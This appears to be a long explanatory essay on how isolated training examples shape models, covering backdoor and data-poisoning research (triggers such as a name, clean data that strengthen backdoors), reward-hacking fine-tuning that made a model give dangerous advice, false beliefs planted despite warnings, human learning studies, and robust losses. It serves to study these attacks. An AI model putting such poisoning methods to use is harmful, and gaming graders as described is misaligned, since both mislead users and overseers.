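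An example that largely fixes a model's behaviour in its region, because there is little other data there, can be called an anchor point. (Research on wrong labels uses the term differently. In *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019), it means an example that almost certainly belongs to its class.)

### Rare overall, unopposed locally

A language model learns what follows a given context, so the most direct evidence about a context is text that contains it. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used were a tiny share of the training text, but if the trigger appeared nowhere else, they supplied all the text that followed it. Izzo's counting formula depends only on their share of the text that follows the trigger.

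A real model also generalises from similar contexts. The text before a trigger may look ordinary, in which case the training data contains many examples of similar text with normal continuations. What the model learns from the poisoned examples depends on how strongly it associates the strange continuation with the trigger rather than with the rest of the context.

A regression with two features shows how this can work. The task feature is 1 for every text of a certain kind, and the trigger feature is 1 only if the trigger is present. In the k poisoned examples, both features and the target are 1, where a target of 1 means that the unwanted behaviour occurs. In the n clean examples, the task feature is 1, and the trigger feature and target are 0. The task feature has weight a and the trigger feature has weight b, and the model predicts the sum of the weights whose features are 1.

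Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on the squared weights, which keeps them small. The total to minimise is

k(1 − a − b)² + na² + λ(a² + b²)

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two equations:

k(1 − a − b) = (n + λ)a

k(1 − a − b) = λb

Solving them for the trigger weight gives

b = k / (k + λ + kλ/(n + λ))

With no clean examples, b is k/(2k + λ). As n grows, b approaches k/(k + λ). The table shows the case where k and λ are both 10.

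| Clean examples | Task weight a | Trigger weight b | Prediction when both features are present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 990 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without clean examples, the task and trigger features always occur together, and the penalty is smallest when they share the weight equally. In clean examples, the task appears without the behaviour, so training pushes the task weight towards zero and raises the trigger weight to make up part of the difference.

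The last two columns show that adding clean data strengthens the backdoor from 0.33 to 0.50 when we test the model on the trigger alone, but weakens it from 0.67 to 0.50, and no further, when we test the trigger together with the original task. No amount of clean data can push the trigger weight down directly, because the trigger feature is zero in every clean example.

### When number matters and when share does

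How λ changes as the data set grows determines whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share. If λ stays at 10, ten poisoned examples give the trigger a weight of about 0.5, whether there are a thousand clean examples or a billion.

But people often add the penalty to the average loss instead of the total, which is equivalent to making λ grow in proportion to the number of examples. The trigger weight then depends only on the share of examples that are poisoned. If λ is a thousandth of the number of examples, ten poisoned examples among 10,000 still give a trigger weight of about 0.5, but ten among a million give only 0.01.

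Pretraining is probably closer to the case with a fixed λ. Stopping plain gradient descent after T steps of size η has roughly the same effect as adding a penalty with weight 1/(ηT) to the average loss, or N/(ηT) to the total loss over N examples. In a single pass through the data, T grows in proportion to N, so the penalty on the total loss stays the same. Weight decay instead acts as a penalty on the average loss, so the share of poisoned examples would matter if training continued until the weights settled. This argument applies to a linear model trained without Adam, but it is consistent with the finding that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share.

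The regression also assumes that the trigger feature never varies in the clean data. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied the case where it does vary, using classifiers that separate two overlapping clouds of points and are trained with a penalty added to the average loss. An attacker shifts some points of one class along a trigger direction and gives them the other class's label. For squared error, they proved that the attack works best along the direction in which the clean data vary least, because the clean data constrain the classifier least there. They found the same pattern in logistic regression and in ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) similarly concludes that the best direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls off most.

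A trigger can also be too far from the clean data. Flynn and colleagues varied the trigger's strength in training and kept it fixed in testing. As the training trigger got stronger, the attack's success rose and then fell. With a very strong trigger, a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned examples, and that weight has little effect when the attacker later uses a weaker trigger. So an isolated example can determine the model's behaviour near itself without much affecting its behaviour closer to the ordinary data.

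Networks that learn their own features may be easier to attack than these linear models. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated how strong a trigger must be when a share π of one class is poisoned. In a linear model, the required strength is proportional to 1/√π, so if the poisoned share is cut to a hundredth, the trigger must be ten times as strong. If the model can learn a feature that detects the trigger, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. Seddik and Seddik derived this for a single artificial neuron with squared error. In their experiments with image classifiers, feature learning also lowered the required strength.

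Seddik and Seddik present this mechanism as consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned documents needed for an attack. It helps explain why a small share of poisoned data is enough, but it doesn't imply that the number is constant. In their formulas, adding clean data weakens the attack if the trigger and the number of poisoned examples stay fixed.

### Clean data that create a backdoor

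In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported a much larger rise in trigger weight in four quite different experiments. They call the effect homeopathic learning, after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger. The table gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour when the trigger was present.

| Experiment | Trigger | Poisoned data alone | With clean data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers, Qwen3-8B | the name Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
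| 19th-century persona, Qwen3-8B | the name Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, Qwen3-8B | an instruction to pass the grading script | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits misread as 7, small image classifier | a white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The number lists in the German experiment work through subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another model's output, even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. The team tested the trained models on everyday requests, such as telling a short story. After training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the models gave at most 4% of their answers in German. In Gemma-3-4b-it, adding clean lists to 15,000 poisoned ones raised the share of German answers from 0% to 98.7%.

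The team also kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate was zero when all the lists were clean or all were poisoned, and it peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate was only 36.7% at that share and peaked when 35% were poisoned, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. But in both sets of runs, a fully poisoned data set had no effect, and replacing most of its lists with clean ones produced a backdoor.

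The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones for the German to appear. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. It also disappeared in all nine settings in which they removed the names from the prompts, including some where the rate of German had previously exceeded 90%.

In the bird-name experiment, the clean examples used the same requests but came from users called James or Alice, and the answers were names from Audubon's book that are still in use. Adding 20,000 of them to 600 poisoned examples produced the rise shown in the table, with Gemma reaching 77.3%. With only 100 poisoned examples but the same total amount of data and training, Gemma stayed at 7.7%. These rates are probably too high, because the AI judge was lenient. A person checked 220 answers that the judge had counted in a related set of Gemma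 runs, and only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona.

The poisoned examples in the third experiment showed reward hacking, or gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task well. In one example, a user asked for a definition and said the score would depend on the share of technical keywords, and the answer was little more than a list of keywords. Every poisoned example included an instruction that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes add instructions like this in the hope that the model will connect the bad behaviour with the instruction and behave well without it.

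The training set always contained 970 examples. When all were poisoned, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time if the instruction was present, only slightly more than the untrained model's 4.3%. With 194 poisoned examples and 776 clean ones, the rate was 15.7%. Some of the answers were dangerous, such as one telling a user to wait after a child might have swallowed a button battery. With an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%. The effect is smaller than in the other experiments, but this setup is closest to what developers do.

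The digit experiment shows most clearly whether the model attributes the behaviour to the trigger or to the rest of the input. The researchers took a classifier that could already read digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label 7. The data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The model then classified 83.5% of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, so it had connected the label mainly with the digits themselves. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of those digits removed that connection. After that, the patch made the model misread 5, 6, 8 and 9 as well, although no poisoned image had contained them.

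All runs in that experiment had the same number of training steps, so adding clean images cut the number of times the model saw each poisoned image from 38 to about 8. The backdoor still grew stronger. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate slightly, to 6.2%.

### How many poisoned examples it took

A handful of poisoned examples wasn't enough to create a backdoor when mixed with clean data. Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on 400 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones. Its rate of German answers at the end of training was 18% with 500 poisoned lists, 33% with 650 and 70% with 1,500. Gemma needed a few thousand poisoned examples in a training set of 30,000 to learn the backdoor.

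The minimum also seemed to depend on mini-batch size. With 500 poisoned lists, mini-batches of 16, 32 or 64 examples produced no German, while two of three runs with mini-batches of 256 reached 24%. When the team kept the mini-batch at 128 and raised the number of clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000, the highest rates in two runs fell from 10% and 24% to 0% and 2%. But with 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rate stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists. So the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share only once there were enough of them.

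### How well the regression explains it

Clarke and colleagues propose a more general version of the ridge example. With k poisoned and n clean examples, the fraction of the behaviour that the model attributes to the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(a + qn))

Here a is no longer a weight but the penalty on attributing the behaviour to the task, and c is the penalty on attributing it to the trigger. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. Setting a = c = λ and q = 1 gives the earlier formula for the trigger weight.

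They assume that c is much larger than a, because a name is a small part of a prompt and the model represents the task much more strongly. With only poisoned data, the easiest fit then attributes almost everything to the task. For their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. Unrelated clean examples, with q = 0, leave it at 0.03. No amount of clean data can raise L above 1/(1 + c/k), which is why a minimum number of poisoned examples is necessary.

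Measurements inside the network support this account. The researchers measured how far training had shifted the hidden state at the end of a prompt in the direction associated with an instruction to answer in German. The instruction itself shifted the hidden state by 736 units. In a model trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, the shift was 100 for prompts with the name Michael and 51 for prompts with other names. In a model trained on 5,000 of those lists and 100,000 clean ones, it was 600 for Michael and close to zero for other names. The model trained only on poisoned lists had learned a weak, general tendency towards German that never appeared in its answers.

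The regression also fails to match other results. It predicts that poisoned examples alone have almost no effect on prompts outside the task, however many there are, but Gemma answered Michael in German every time after training on 200,000 poisoned lists and no clean data. The regression has no mini-batches, so it can't explain why their size mattered, and it doesn't account for the role of Adam. The team also found no homeopathic learning with a data set of risky financial advice, which made the model misaligned without clean data. All the language-model experiments involved fine-tuning two small open models, almost always with adapters, so we don't know whether clean data have this effect in pretraining.

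### Why a Huber-type loss doesn't solve the problem

A robust loss caps the effect of a large error, but an isolated example can dominate without a large error. If we fit the six points from the leverage example by absolute error instead of squared error, the line moves from near the isolated point to exactly through it, and also passes through the ordinary point at x = 2.

For each unit of slope, turning a flat line around the point at x = 2 brings it 18 units closer to the isolated point and moves it away from the four other ordinary points by a total of 6 units. The total error therefore falls until the line reaches the isolated point, and this would be true even if that point had a y-value of ten million.

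In terms of the gradient, an example pulls on the slope with a strength equal to

(slope of the loss at the example's error) × x

Absolute error and Huber's loss limit the effect of an example's error on the fit, but not the effect of its input. Similarly, the gradient in a language model's last layer is a bounded error multiplied by the hidden state, which is that layer's input.

*Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (2015) explains that Huber-type estimates resist outliers in the noise but not in the inputs. In *Least Median of Squares Regression*, Rousseeuw (1984) wrote that leverage points reduce the breakdown point of these estimates to zero in large samples. *Robust Linear Regression* (2014) gives a breakdown point of 1/n, the same as for least squares, for absolute error and every other loss of this type whose slope never declines.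 The same losses have a breakdown point of about one half when we estimate a single typical value, where there are no inputs to corrupt.

Things change if we can trust the inputs and only the targets may be wrong. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust M-Estimators in Linear Models*, show that the breakdown point then depends on how the inputs are arranged. Suppose there are only two kinds of input, as in the ridge example, and k examples contain the trigger while a larger number do not. The number of bad targets needed to push the estimate arbitrarily far is

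(k + 1)/2, rounded down

If 250 examples contain the trigger, 125 bad ones are enough, even if there are a billion clean examples without it. No unpenalised regression method of the usual kind can do better, where "usual" means that adding a linear trend to the targets adds the same trend to the fit. This includes redescending losses. (Ridge regression is an exception, because its penalty pulls the weights towards zero whatever the targets are.)

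An attacker who invents a trigger supplies all 250 examples that contain it. Robust methods fit the majority of examples, but the poisoned examples are the majority among inputs that contain the trigger, which are the only inputs the backdoor affects. A trigger weight of 1 and a task weight of 0 also fit every poisoned and clean example perfectly, so once the model learns these weights, a robust loss has no errors left to limit. A redescending loss might still slow or prevent the learning of a backdoor, because the poisoned examples fit badly at the start of training and would produce little gradient then.

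Rousseeuw recounts that statisticians responded to leverage points by introducing generalised M-estimators, which also limit the effect of unusual inputs by giving less weight to an example whose x is far from the others. But this can also reduce the weight of correct examples with unusual inputs, such as the only web page describing a village's dialect. *Measurement Errors as Bad Leverage Points* notes that very robust methods often reduce the weight of good leverage points, and even of some ordinary observations, along with the bad ones.

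## Do people really discount most of their experience?

Critics of standard training often point to people as proof that a learner can be more selective. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* gives the example of a seven-year-old who sees an addition problem and a calculus problem. The child learns from the addition and ignores the calculus, without trying to memorise the shapes of symbols they don't understand. Standard training doesn't let a language model ignore the calculus, because predicting any symbol better lowers its loss.

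The essay makes a similar point about chess. A model that learned to predict the moves in every recorded game would learn to play well, but it would also learn the mistakes weak players make and which openings were fashionable in the 1960s. Which details deserve attention depends on the purpose. For example, the grain of a wooden floor matters to someone painting it but not to people discussing politics in the room.

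In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern contrasts GPT-3, which can memorise whole pages after training on them once, with people, many of whom can't say which way Lincoln faces on an American penny. Gwern suggests that the brain is enormous relative to its data and learns from a small, diverse and heavily filtered set of experiences at a very high learning rate. This would make it generalise well and memorise little. The essay presents the idea as speculation that researchers could test by training models with trillions of weights for relatively few steps at high learning rates.

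A learner can be selective about its experiences by never taking some in, by giving large errors less weight, or by doubting the source. Only the weight given to large errors corresponds directly to the choice of loss function.

### How much people take in and keep

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that the human senses gather about a billion bits per second, while people think and act at about ten bits per second. By those figures, people seem to discard all but about one bit in 100 million.

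Gwern considers the raw sensory figure meaningless because most of the input is predictable. Someone staring at a computer screen receives almost the same picture from one second to the next. The lower figure measures how fast people act on information, not how much they store.

Results from memory tests are less extreme. In 2008, Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each. Afterwards, people saw pairs of pictures and picked the one they had seen before 92% of the time when the other showed a different kind of object, and 87% of the time when it showed the same object in a different state. Forgotten experiences can also leave traces. Gwern notes that people who can't recall their early childhood still react faster to some things from it and need fewer hints to recognise them.

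Language models also lose most of their training text. The smallest Llama 3 model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 60,000 gigabytes of text at roughly four bytes per token, but its 8 billion weights take up only about 16 gigabytes. Since people and models both compress heavily, it matters more what determines the part they keep.

The child with the calculus problem probably doesn't pay attention to it. The child never tries to predict the next symbol, so there is no error to weigh. Developers do something similar for a model when they remove pages from its training data. But children don't seem especially good at choosing what to learn from. Gwern points out that they will watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a new game almost at random.

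### The loss people use when they aim

Researchers study how people weigh errors of different sizes by giving them a task with lopsided noise. Suppose your darts land 1 cm to the left of where you aim four times out of five, and 4 cm to the right the fifth time. These errors average zero, so you would minimise squared error by aiming straight at the target. To minimise absolute error, you would aim 1 cm to the right, so that four darts hit and the fifth misses by 5 cm.

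Now suppose the loss is the size of the error raised to a power α. The best shift to the right, s, satisfies

((4 + s) / (1 − s))^(α − 1) = 4

The shift is zero when α = 2 and approaches 1 cm as α falls towards 1. At α = 1.7, it is 0.39 cm. A researcher can therefore use where people aim to infer the loss that best describes their behaviour.

Körding and Wolpert used this method in 2004 in a pointing task with very small errors and found an exponent of about 1.7. People's loss grew more slowly than squared error for large misses, which supports the idea of a robust human loss.

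However, a loss with an exponent of 1.7 is not robust in the statistical sense, because the influence of a single error has no upper limit. The slope of the loss is proportional to the error raised to the power 0.7, so an error ten times as large has about five times the influence.

Körding and Wolpert's results also fitted an inverted bell curve, a loss that flattens for large errors, so very large misses have almost no influence. The two curves are hard to tell apart when all the errors are small. Sensinger, Aleman-Zapata and Englehart (2015), in *Do Cost Functions for Tracking Error Generalize across Tasks*, therefore tested 24 people on a much noisier task. People used muscle signals, picked up by electrodes on the forearm, to keep a cursor on a moving wave while the computer added lopsided noise. Even without the added noise, their typical error was 30 to 45 times as large as in the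 pointing task.

The best exponent was 1.69, almost the same as before. The inverted bell curve fitted about as well, but only after the researchers made it more than eight times as wide. If people ignored errors beyond a fixed size, the original width should have worked. Sensinger and colleagues concluded that the loss doesn't flatten out for large errors. People might instead judge an error against the usual noise of the task, much as Hampel set the thresholds of his robust loss in multiples of the typical deviation.

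In a third experiment, people showed no sign of discounting large errors. *Dissociating error-based and reinforcement-based loss functions during sensorimotor learning* (Cashaback, McGregor and colleagues, 2017) had 30 people make 2,000 reaches each while a computer shifted the cursor sideways by lopsided random amounts. The average exponent was 1.99, almost exactly squared error. It did not differ significantly from Körding and Wolpert's value either, so the experiments don't flatly contradict each other. The shifts covered only about 3 cm, and people may discount errors more over a wider range.

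The type of feedback mattered more than the exponent. In a second experiment with 90 people, those who learned only whether they had hit the target moved towards the aim that gave the most hits. Those who could also see their errors kept minimising squared error, even though they repeatedly missed the target and so didn't earn the two cents paid for each hit. Cashaback and colleagues had expected the reward to matter more.

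People's loss also seems to depend on how much data they have. In *What Loss Functions Do Humans Optimize When They Perform Regression and Classification*, Ryu and Srinivasan (2023) asked 23 people to place a horizontal line where it best described a cloud of dots. The best-fitting exponent was 1.7 with 20 dots, 1.2 with 400 and 0.7 with 8,000.

| Task | Best-fitting exponent | Change in pull when the error grows tenfold |
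|---|---|---|
| Pointing, very small errors | about 1.7 | 5 times |
| Tracking with muscle signals | 1.69 | 4.9 times |
| Reaching with a shifted cursor | 1.99 | 9.8 times |
| Line through 20 dots | 1.7 | 5 times |
| Line through 400 dots | 1.2 | 1.6 times |
| Line through 8,000 dots | 0.7 | 0.5 times |

A distant point pulls less than a near one only in the last row. With thousands of dots, people may see a solid band and place the line near its densest part. Individuals varied a lot, and a wide range of exponents fitted almost equally well, so the trend is more informative than the exact values. It suggests that people discount outliers most when they can see plenty of other data. A poisoned trigger creates the opposite situation, because hardly any other data are relevant to it.

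Ryu and Srinivasan also asked people to separate dots of two colours with a line. Of the losses they compared, the best fit was a version of logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for a choice between two options. This makes it harder to argue that people must be using something quite different, though it doesn't show that the brain computes cross-entropy.

### Learning from large errors

Placing a line through visible dots is a one-off judgement, so to compare people with a model in training, we also need to know how much an error changes what they do next. *Sensitivity to prediction error in reach adaptation* (2012) reports that people who experienced random errors while reaching learned relatively less from large errors than from small ones.

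Wei and Körding proposed an explanation in 2009. A small miss is probably your own fault, so you should adjust your aim, but a very large one more likely has an outside cause, so you can learn little about your aim from it. A learner that followed this rule exactly would behave as if it were minimizing a redescending loss, with corrections that first grow with the size of the miss and then shrink towards zero.

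"Relatively less" can be misleading, though. If someone corrects by 1° after both a 5° error and a 50° error, the correction falls from 20% of the error to 2%, but the large error changes their behaviour just as much as the small one. Kim, Morehead and colleagues (2018) found this pattern in *Invariant errors reveal limitations in motor correction*. They showed eight groups of 12 people a cursor that always travelled at a fixed angle to the target, wherever the hand went. Each group saw a different angle, from 0° to 45°. The speed of learning rose with the error up to about 4.4° and then levelled off, as influence does under Huber's loss.

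The researchers had explained the trick to everyone and told them to ignore the cursor, but every group with a non-zero angle adapted without intending to. In a longer experiment, a constant error of 1.75° eventually shifted people's reaches by about 25°, as much as an error of 15° did. The corrections kept adding up because the small error never went away.

*Perceptual error based on Bayesian cue combination drives implicit motor adaptation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extended the range of errors to 95° with 84 people. Errors of 8°, 16° and 32° had similar effects, while 64° and 95° had significantly smaller ones. So people do discount very large errors to some extent, but perhaps because the cursor is harder to locate rather than because they judge the errors irrelevant. They were looking at the target, so a cursor far from it appeared at the edge of their vision. In a separate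 test, people's uncertainty about the cursor's direction was seven times as large at 64° as at 4°.

A model that gave blurred signals less weight explained 97.5% of the variation in learning across the groups, compared with 71.1% for a model based on Wei and Körding's idea. Zhang and colleagues also blurred the cursor deliberately, which weakened learning from large errors but not from small ones. This kind of discounting depends on how clear the signal is. A language model receives every token exactly as written, whether it comes from a textbook or a hoax, so it has no equivalent of blur.

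### Odd items in an average

The best evidence for robust human judgement comes from experiments on averaging. In 2011, de Gardelle and Summerfield showed people several coloured shapes at once and asked about their average colour or shape. They gave less weight to the extreme items. *Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations* traces the finding to earlier work by Haberman and Whitney, in which people discounted the outlying faces when judging the average emotion of a group.

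*Robust averaging of emotional faces and its association with psychotic-like experiences* measured the size of this effect in 206 people, who judged sets of eight faces. The four middle faces had an average weight of 0.44 in their judgements and the four most extreme had 0.20, so an extreme face still counted almost half as much as a typical one. When the faces in a set were similar to each other, the two weights did not differ significantly.

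An ideal observer would give equally trustworthy items equal weight. Computer simulations in *Robust averaging protects decisions from noise in neural computations* show that discounting outliers can nevertheless improve decisions when the brain adds its own noise late in processing. Participants who discounted outliers more also did better at the task. The habit may therefore compensate for a limitation of the brain, and a computer without that limitation would not necessarily benefit from copying it.

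Attention also contributes. When people compared the average of a display of numbers with a reference value, they looked more often at numbers near that value. But when people view natural scenes, unusual things usually attract their gaze.

### When one experience is enough

In other situations, rare events have a very strong effect. In the 1960s, John Garcia and colleagues found that a single illness, hours after tasting something new, often made a rat avoid that taste from then on. Bernstein similarly reported in 1978 that children who ate an unusual ice cream before chemotherapy that made them sick were much less likely to choose it again weeks later.

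Taste aversion looks a lot like the effect of an isolated training example. Animals learn it much more readily for new foods than for familiar ones, presumably because they have already eaten the familiar foods many times without getting sick. But animals have limits on what they can easily associate that a language model lacks. Garcia's rats connected illness with tastes but hardly at all with lights and sounds, whereas they connected electric shocks with lights and sounds. Evolution seems to have limited which single examples can teach an animal so much.

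Shocking events can produce memories that feel almost photographic. On 12 September 2001, Talarico and Rubin asked 54 students how they had heard about the previous day's attacks, and about an ordinary recent event. Over the following months, both memories became less consistent at about the same rate. But the shock had made the students more confident in their memories of the attacks, which still seemed vivid and accurate to them.

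Extreme outcomes can also distort choices. In experiments that Ludvig, Madan and Spetch published in 2014, people learned by trial and error how many points each option would add or take away. They chose between a certain gain of 20 points and an equal chance of gaining 40 or nothing, and between a certain loss of 20 points and an equal chance of losing 40 or nothing. They gambled more often for gains than for losses, as they would if the best and worst outcomes, +40 and −40, carried too much weight in memory. A robust average would have given those outcomes less weight.

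Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino showed in 1977 that repetition makes people rate plausible statements as more likely to be true. Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that this can happen even when people know the right answer. This effect is perhaps the closest human parallel to a set of poisoned documents, since none of the repetitions needs to be surprising or persuasive.

### Learning from text marked as false

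People can also judge who is speaking. By age four, children prefer to learn new words from someone who has named familiar objects correctly over someone who has named them wrongly. Adults judge sources too, but they can retain the information without that judgement. Hovland and Weiss found in 1951 that people at first discounted articles from sources they distrusted, but agreed with the articles more four weeks later. Later researchers reproduced this only under certain conditions.

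Language models have a more serious version of the problem. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from Alibaba, on documents about six invented claims. One was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document presented its claim as true, but opened and closed with several sentences warning that it was completely false. The researchers trained a separate model for each claim and asked each model 50 questions to test whether it believed the claim. They called the result "negation neglect".

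| How the model met the claim | Average rate of belief |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Fine-tuning on documents with warnings that also gave the true facts | 39.9% |
| Reading documents with warnings in the prompt | 15.3% |

Models still came to believe the claim when a warning appeared before and after every sentence that mentioned it, or when the text labelled it as fiction or gave it a 3% chance of being true. In a smaller Qwen model, belief rose from 12% to more than 97% with labels of this kind. But when the sentence itself contained the denial, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief was 0% for one of the two claims tested and 7% for the other.

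The effect can extend to behaviour. One model learned to give harmful answers from example conversations that came with an instruction not to answer that way, though other models did not.

People use such warnings much better, but not perfectly. In a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report blamed paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They did this less often when the correction gave another cause, such as arson. Similarly, the language model treated the Olympic story as true less often when the warning named the real winner.

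The comparison puts the model at some disadvantage, because the fine-tuning consisted of many documents about a single false claim. Pretrained models treat Harry Potter as fictional, although that may be because so much other text describes him that way. The researchers also trained only adapters, and nobody has shown how strong the effect is in pretraining.

### Loss, attention and trust

In the negation experiments, the researchers first trained a model on the marked documents while also training it to deny the claim in conversation. Its loss on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12. Training without the denials gave the same loss but produced a model that believed the claim. Cross-entropy on those documents therefore did not favour belief over disbelief. When the researchers removed the denials and continued training, belief quickly returned, so something other than the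 final loss must have favoured it.

The loss does play a part in another result. The claim with the 7% belief rate was that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was a dentist. Every document said he was not, but training still raised the probability of "dentist" in texts about him. When the researchers left words related to dentistry out of the loss, belief fell to 1.6%. This changed which tokens the loss counts without changing how steeply the loss rises with error.

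People and models differ less in how they weight large errors than the essays suggest. In most of the aiming tasks, the effect of an error on people kept growing with its size, while the gradient of cross-entropy on the logits levels off. People's automatic corrections level off too. Centimetres and logits are different quantities, so we can't say which learner is more robust overall, but these experiments don't show that people's good sense comes from a loss that gives large errors less weight.

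People and models differ more in what they attend to before an error occurs than in how they attend to errors afterward. People's goals and existing understanding lead them to pass over most of what they could learn from, while a model trains on whatever its developers leave in the data. Gwern's proposal mainly addresses this earlier stage, since it relies on filtered data, a larger network and a higher learning rate.

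The model's ability to judge sources is less of a problem than how training uses that ability. The same model mostly rejected the false claims when it read the marked documents in a prompt, so it could understand the warnings. But standard training changes the weights without first checking whether the model judges a document to be true. People's judgements do affect what they learn, even if some false information gets through. A robust loss would not make a model's learning depend on such judgements, because it would discount a true report of an unlikely event as readily as a lie.

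## How do robust losses limit outliers, and what do they give up?

Most robust losses for neural networks come from research on image classifiers, whose training pictures are sometimes mislabeled, such as a cat marked as a dog. The same formulas work for a language model, with the next token as the label and the vocabulary as the classes. The main difference is that a picture usually has one right label, while a text often has many reasonable continuations.

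### Turning down the gradient

These losses all depend on p, the probability the model gives to the observed label. Mean absolute error adds up the distances between the predicted probabilities and a vector with a 1 for the observed label and a 0 for every other. The observed label is off by 1 − p, and the others together are off by the same amount, so the sum is 2 − 2p. Without the factor of 2, which makes no difference to the result, this is

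mean absolute error = 1 − p

The generalised cross-entropy of Zhang and Sabuncu covers the range between this loss and ordinary cross-entropy:

generalised cross-entropy = (1 − p^q) / q

At q = 1 it equals mean absolute error, and as q approaches 0 it turns into −log p. The slope with respect to p is −1/p for cross-entropy and −p^(q−1) for the generalised version, which is p^q times as large. The rest of the calculation, how p depends on the weights, is the same for both. So for every weight in the model,

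generalised gradient = p^q × cross-entropy gradient

The table shows the size of the gradient on the observed label's logit. Zhang and Sabuncu used q = 0.7 in most of their experiments.

| Probability of the observed label | Cross-entropy | Generalised, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error | Share kept at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.09 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 62% |
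| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 20% |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0079 | 0.001 | 0.8% |

Here, mean absolute error measures a difference in probability, and the probability of a very unlikely label barely changes with its logit. The label's pull therefore fades to zero, as a distant value's does with Hampel's redescending loss. In the example with five numbers, by contrast, a distant value pulls on the median as hard as a near one.

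Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, kept cross-entropy and added a second term in which the prediction and the label swap places. Swapping them requires the logarithm of zero, which they replaced with a negative constant A. The extra term then becomes a multiple of mean absolute error:

symmetric cross-entropy = α × (−log p) + β × |A| × (1 − p)

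Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by α + β|A|p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the label. The experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, used α = 0.1, β = 1 and A = −4. The factor is then 3.7 for a label with a probability of 0.9 and 0.104 for one with a probability of 0.001. It never falls below α, so even a label with a probability near zero keeps at least a tenth of its cross-entropy gradient.

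Loss truncation drops suspicious examples altogether. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) first train a model normally. They then track the losses on the last 10,000 examples and set the loss to zero for any new example whose loss would fall in the top fraction c of those losses.

Their reasoning starts from the total variation distance, which measures how well the best possible judge could tell the model's text from the real text. It is 0 if the judge can only guess and 1 if the judge is always right. Suppose a model matches 90% of the data perfectly and gives the other 10% a probability of zero. The distance is only 0.1, but the average cross-entropy is infinite. Kang and Hashimoto proved that training on what remains after removing a share c still limits the distance:

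distance² ≤ ½ × (excess cross-entropy on the remaining data) + 2c + c²

"Excess" here means the amount above the lowest cross-entropy that any model could reach on that data.

Truncation works only if a high loss is a good sign of a bad example. Kang and Hashimoto checked 300 news headlines from a data set used to train summarisers, and found that 35% contained information missing from the article, such as the word "Thursday". These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others, and made up more than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40. High loss is a less useful sign when much of the data is bad. *Don't Take It Literally* (2021), a paper on another loss for text generation, reports that truncation sometimes helped slightly with little or moderate noise but handled heavy noise poorly, and attributes this to truncation simply ignoring high-loss data.

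### Why evenly spread errors cancel out

There is a mathematical reason to expect mean absolute error to resist wrong labels. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values for all k possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the model predicts:

L(label 1) + L(label 2) + … + L(label k) = C

If the loss is mean absolute error and there are ten classes, its values for the ten possible labels always add up to 10 − 1 = 9, because the predicted probabilities add up to 1. For cross-entropy, the sum depends on the prediction. It is about 23 if the model gives every class a probability of 0.1, and about 62 if it gives one class 0.991 and the others 0.001 each.

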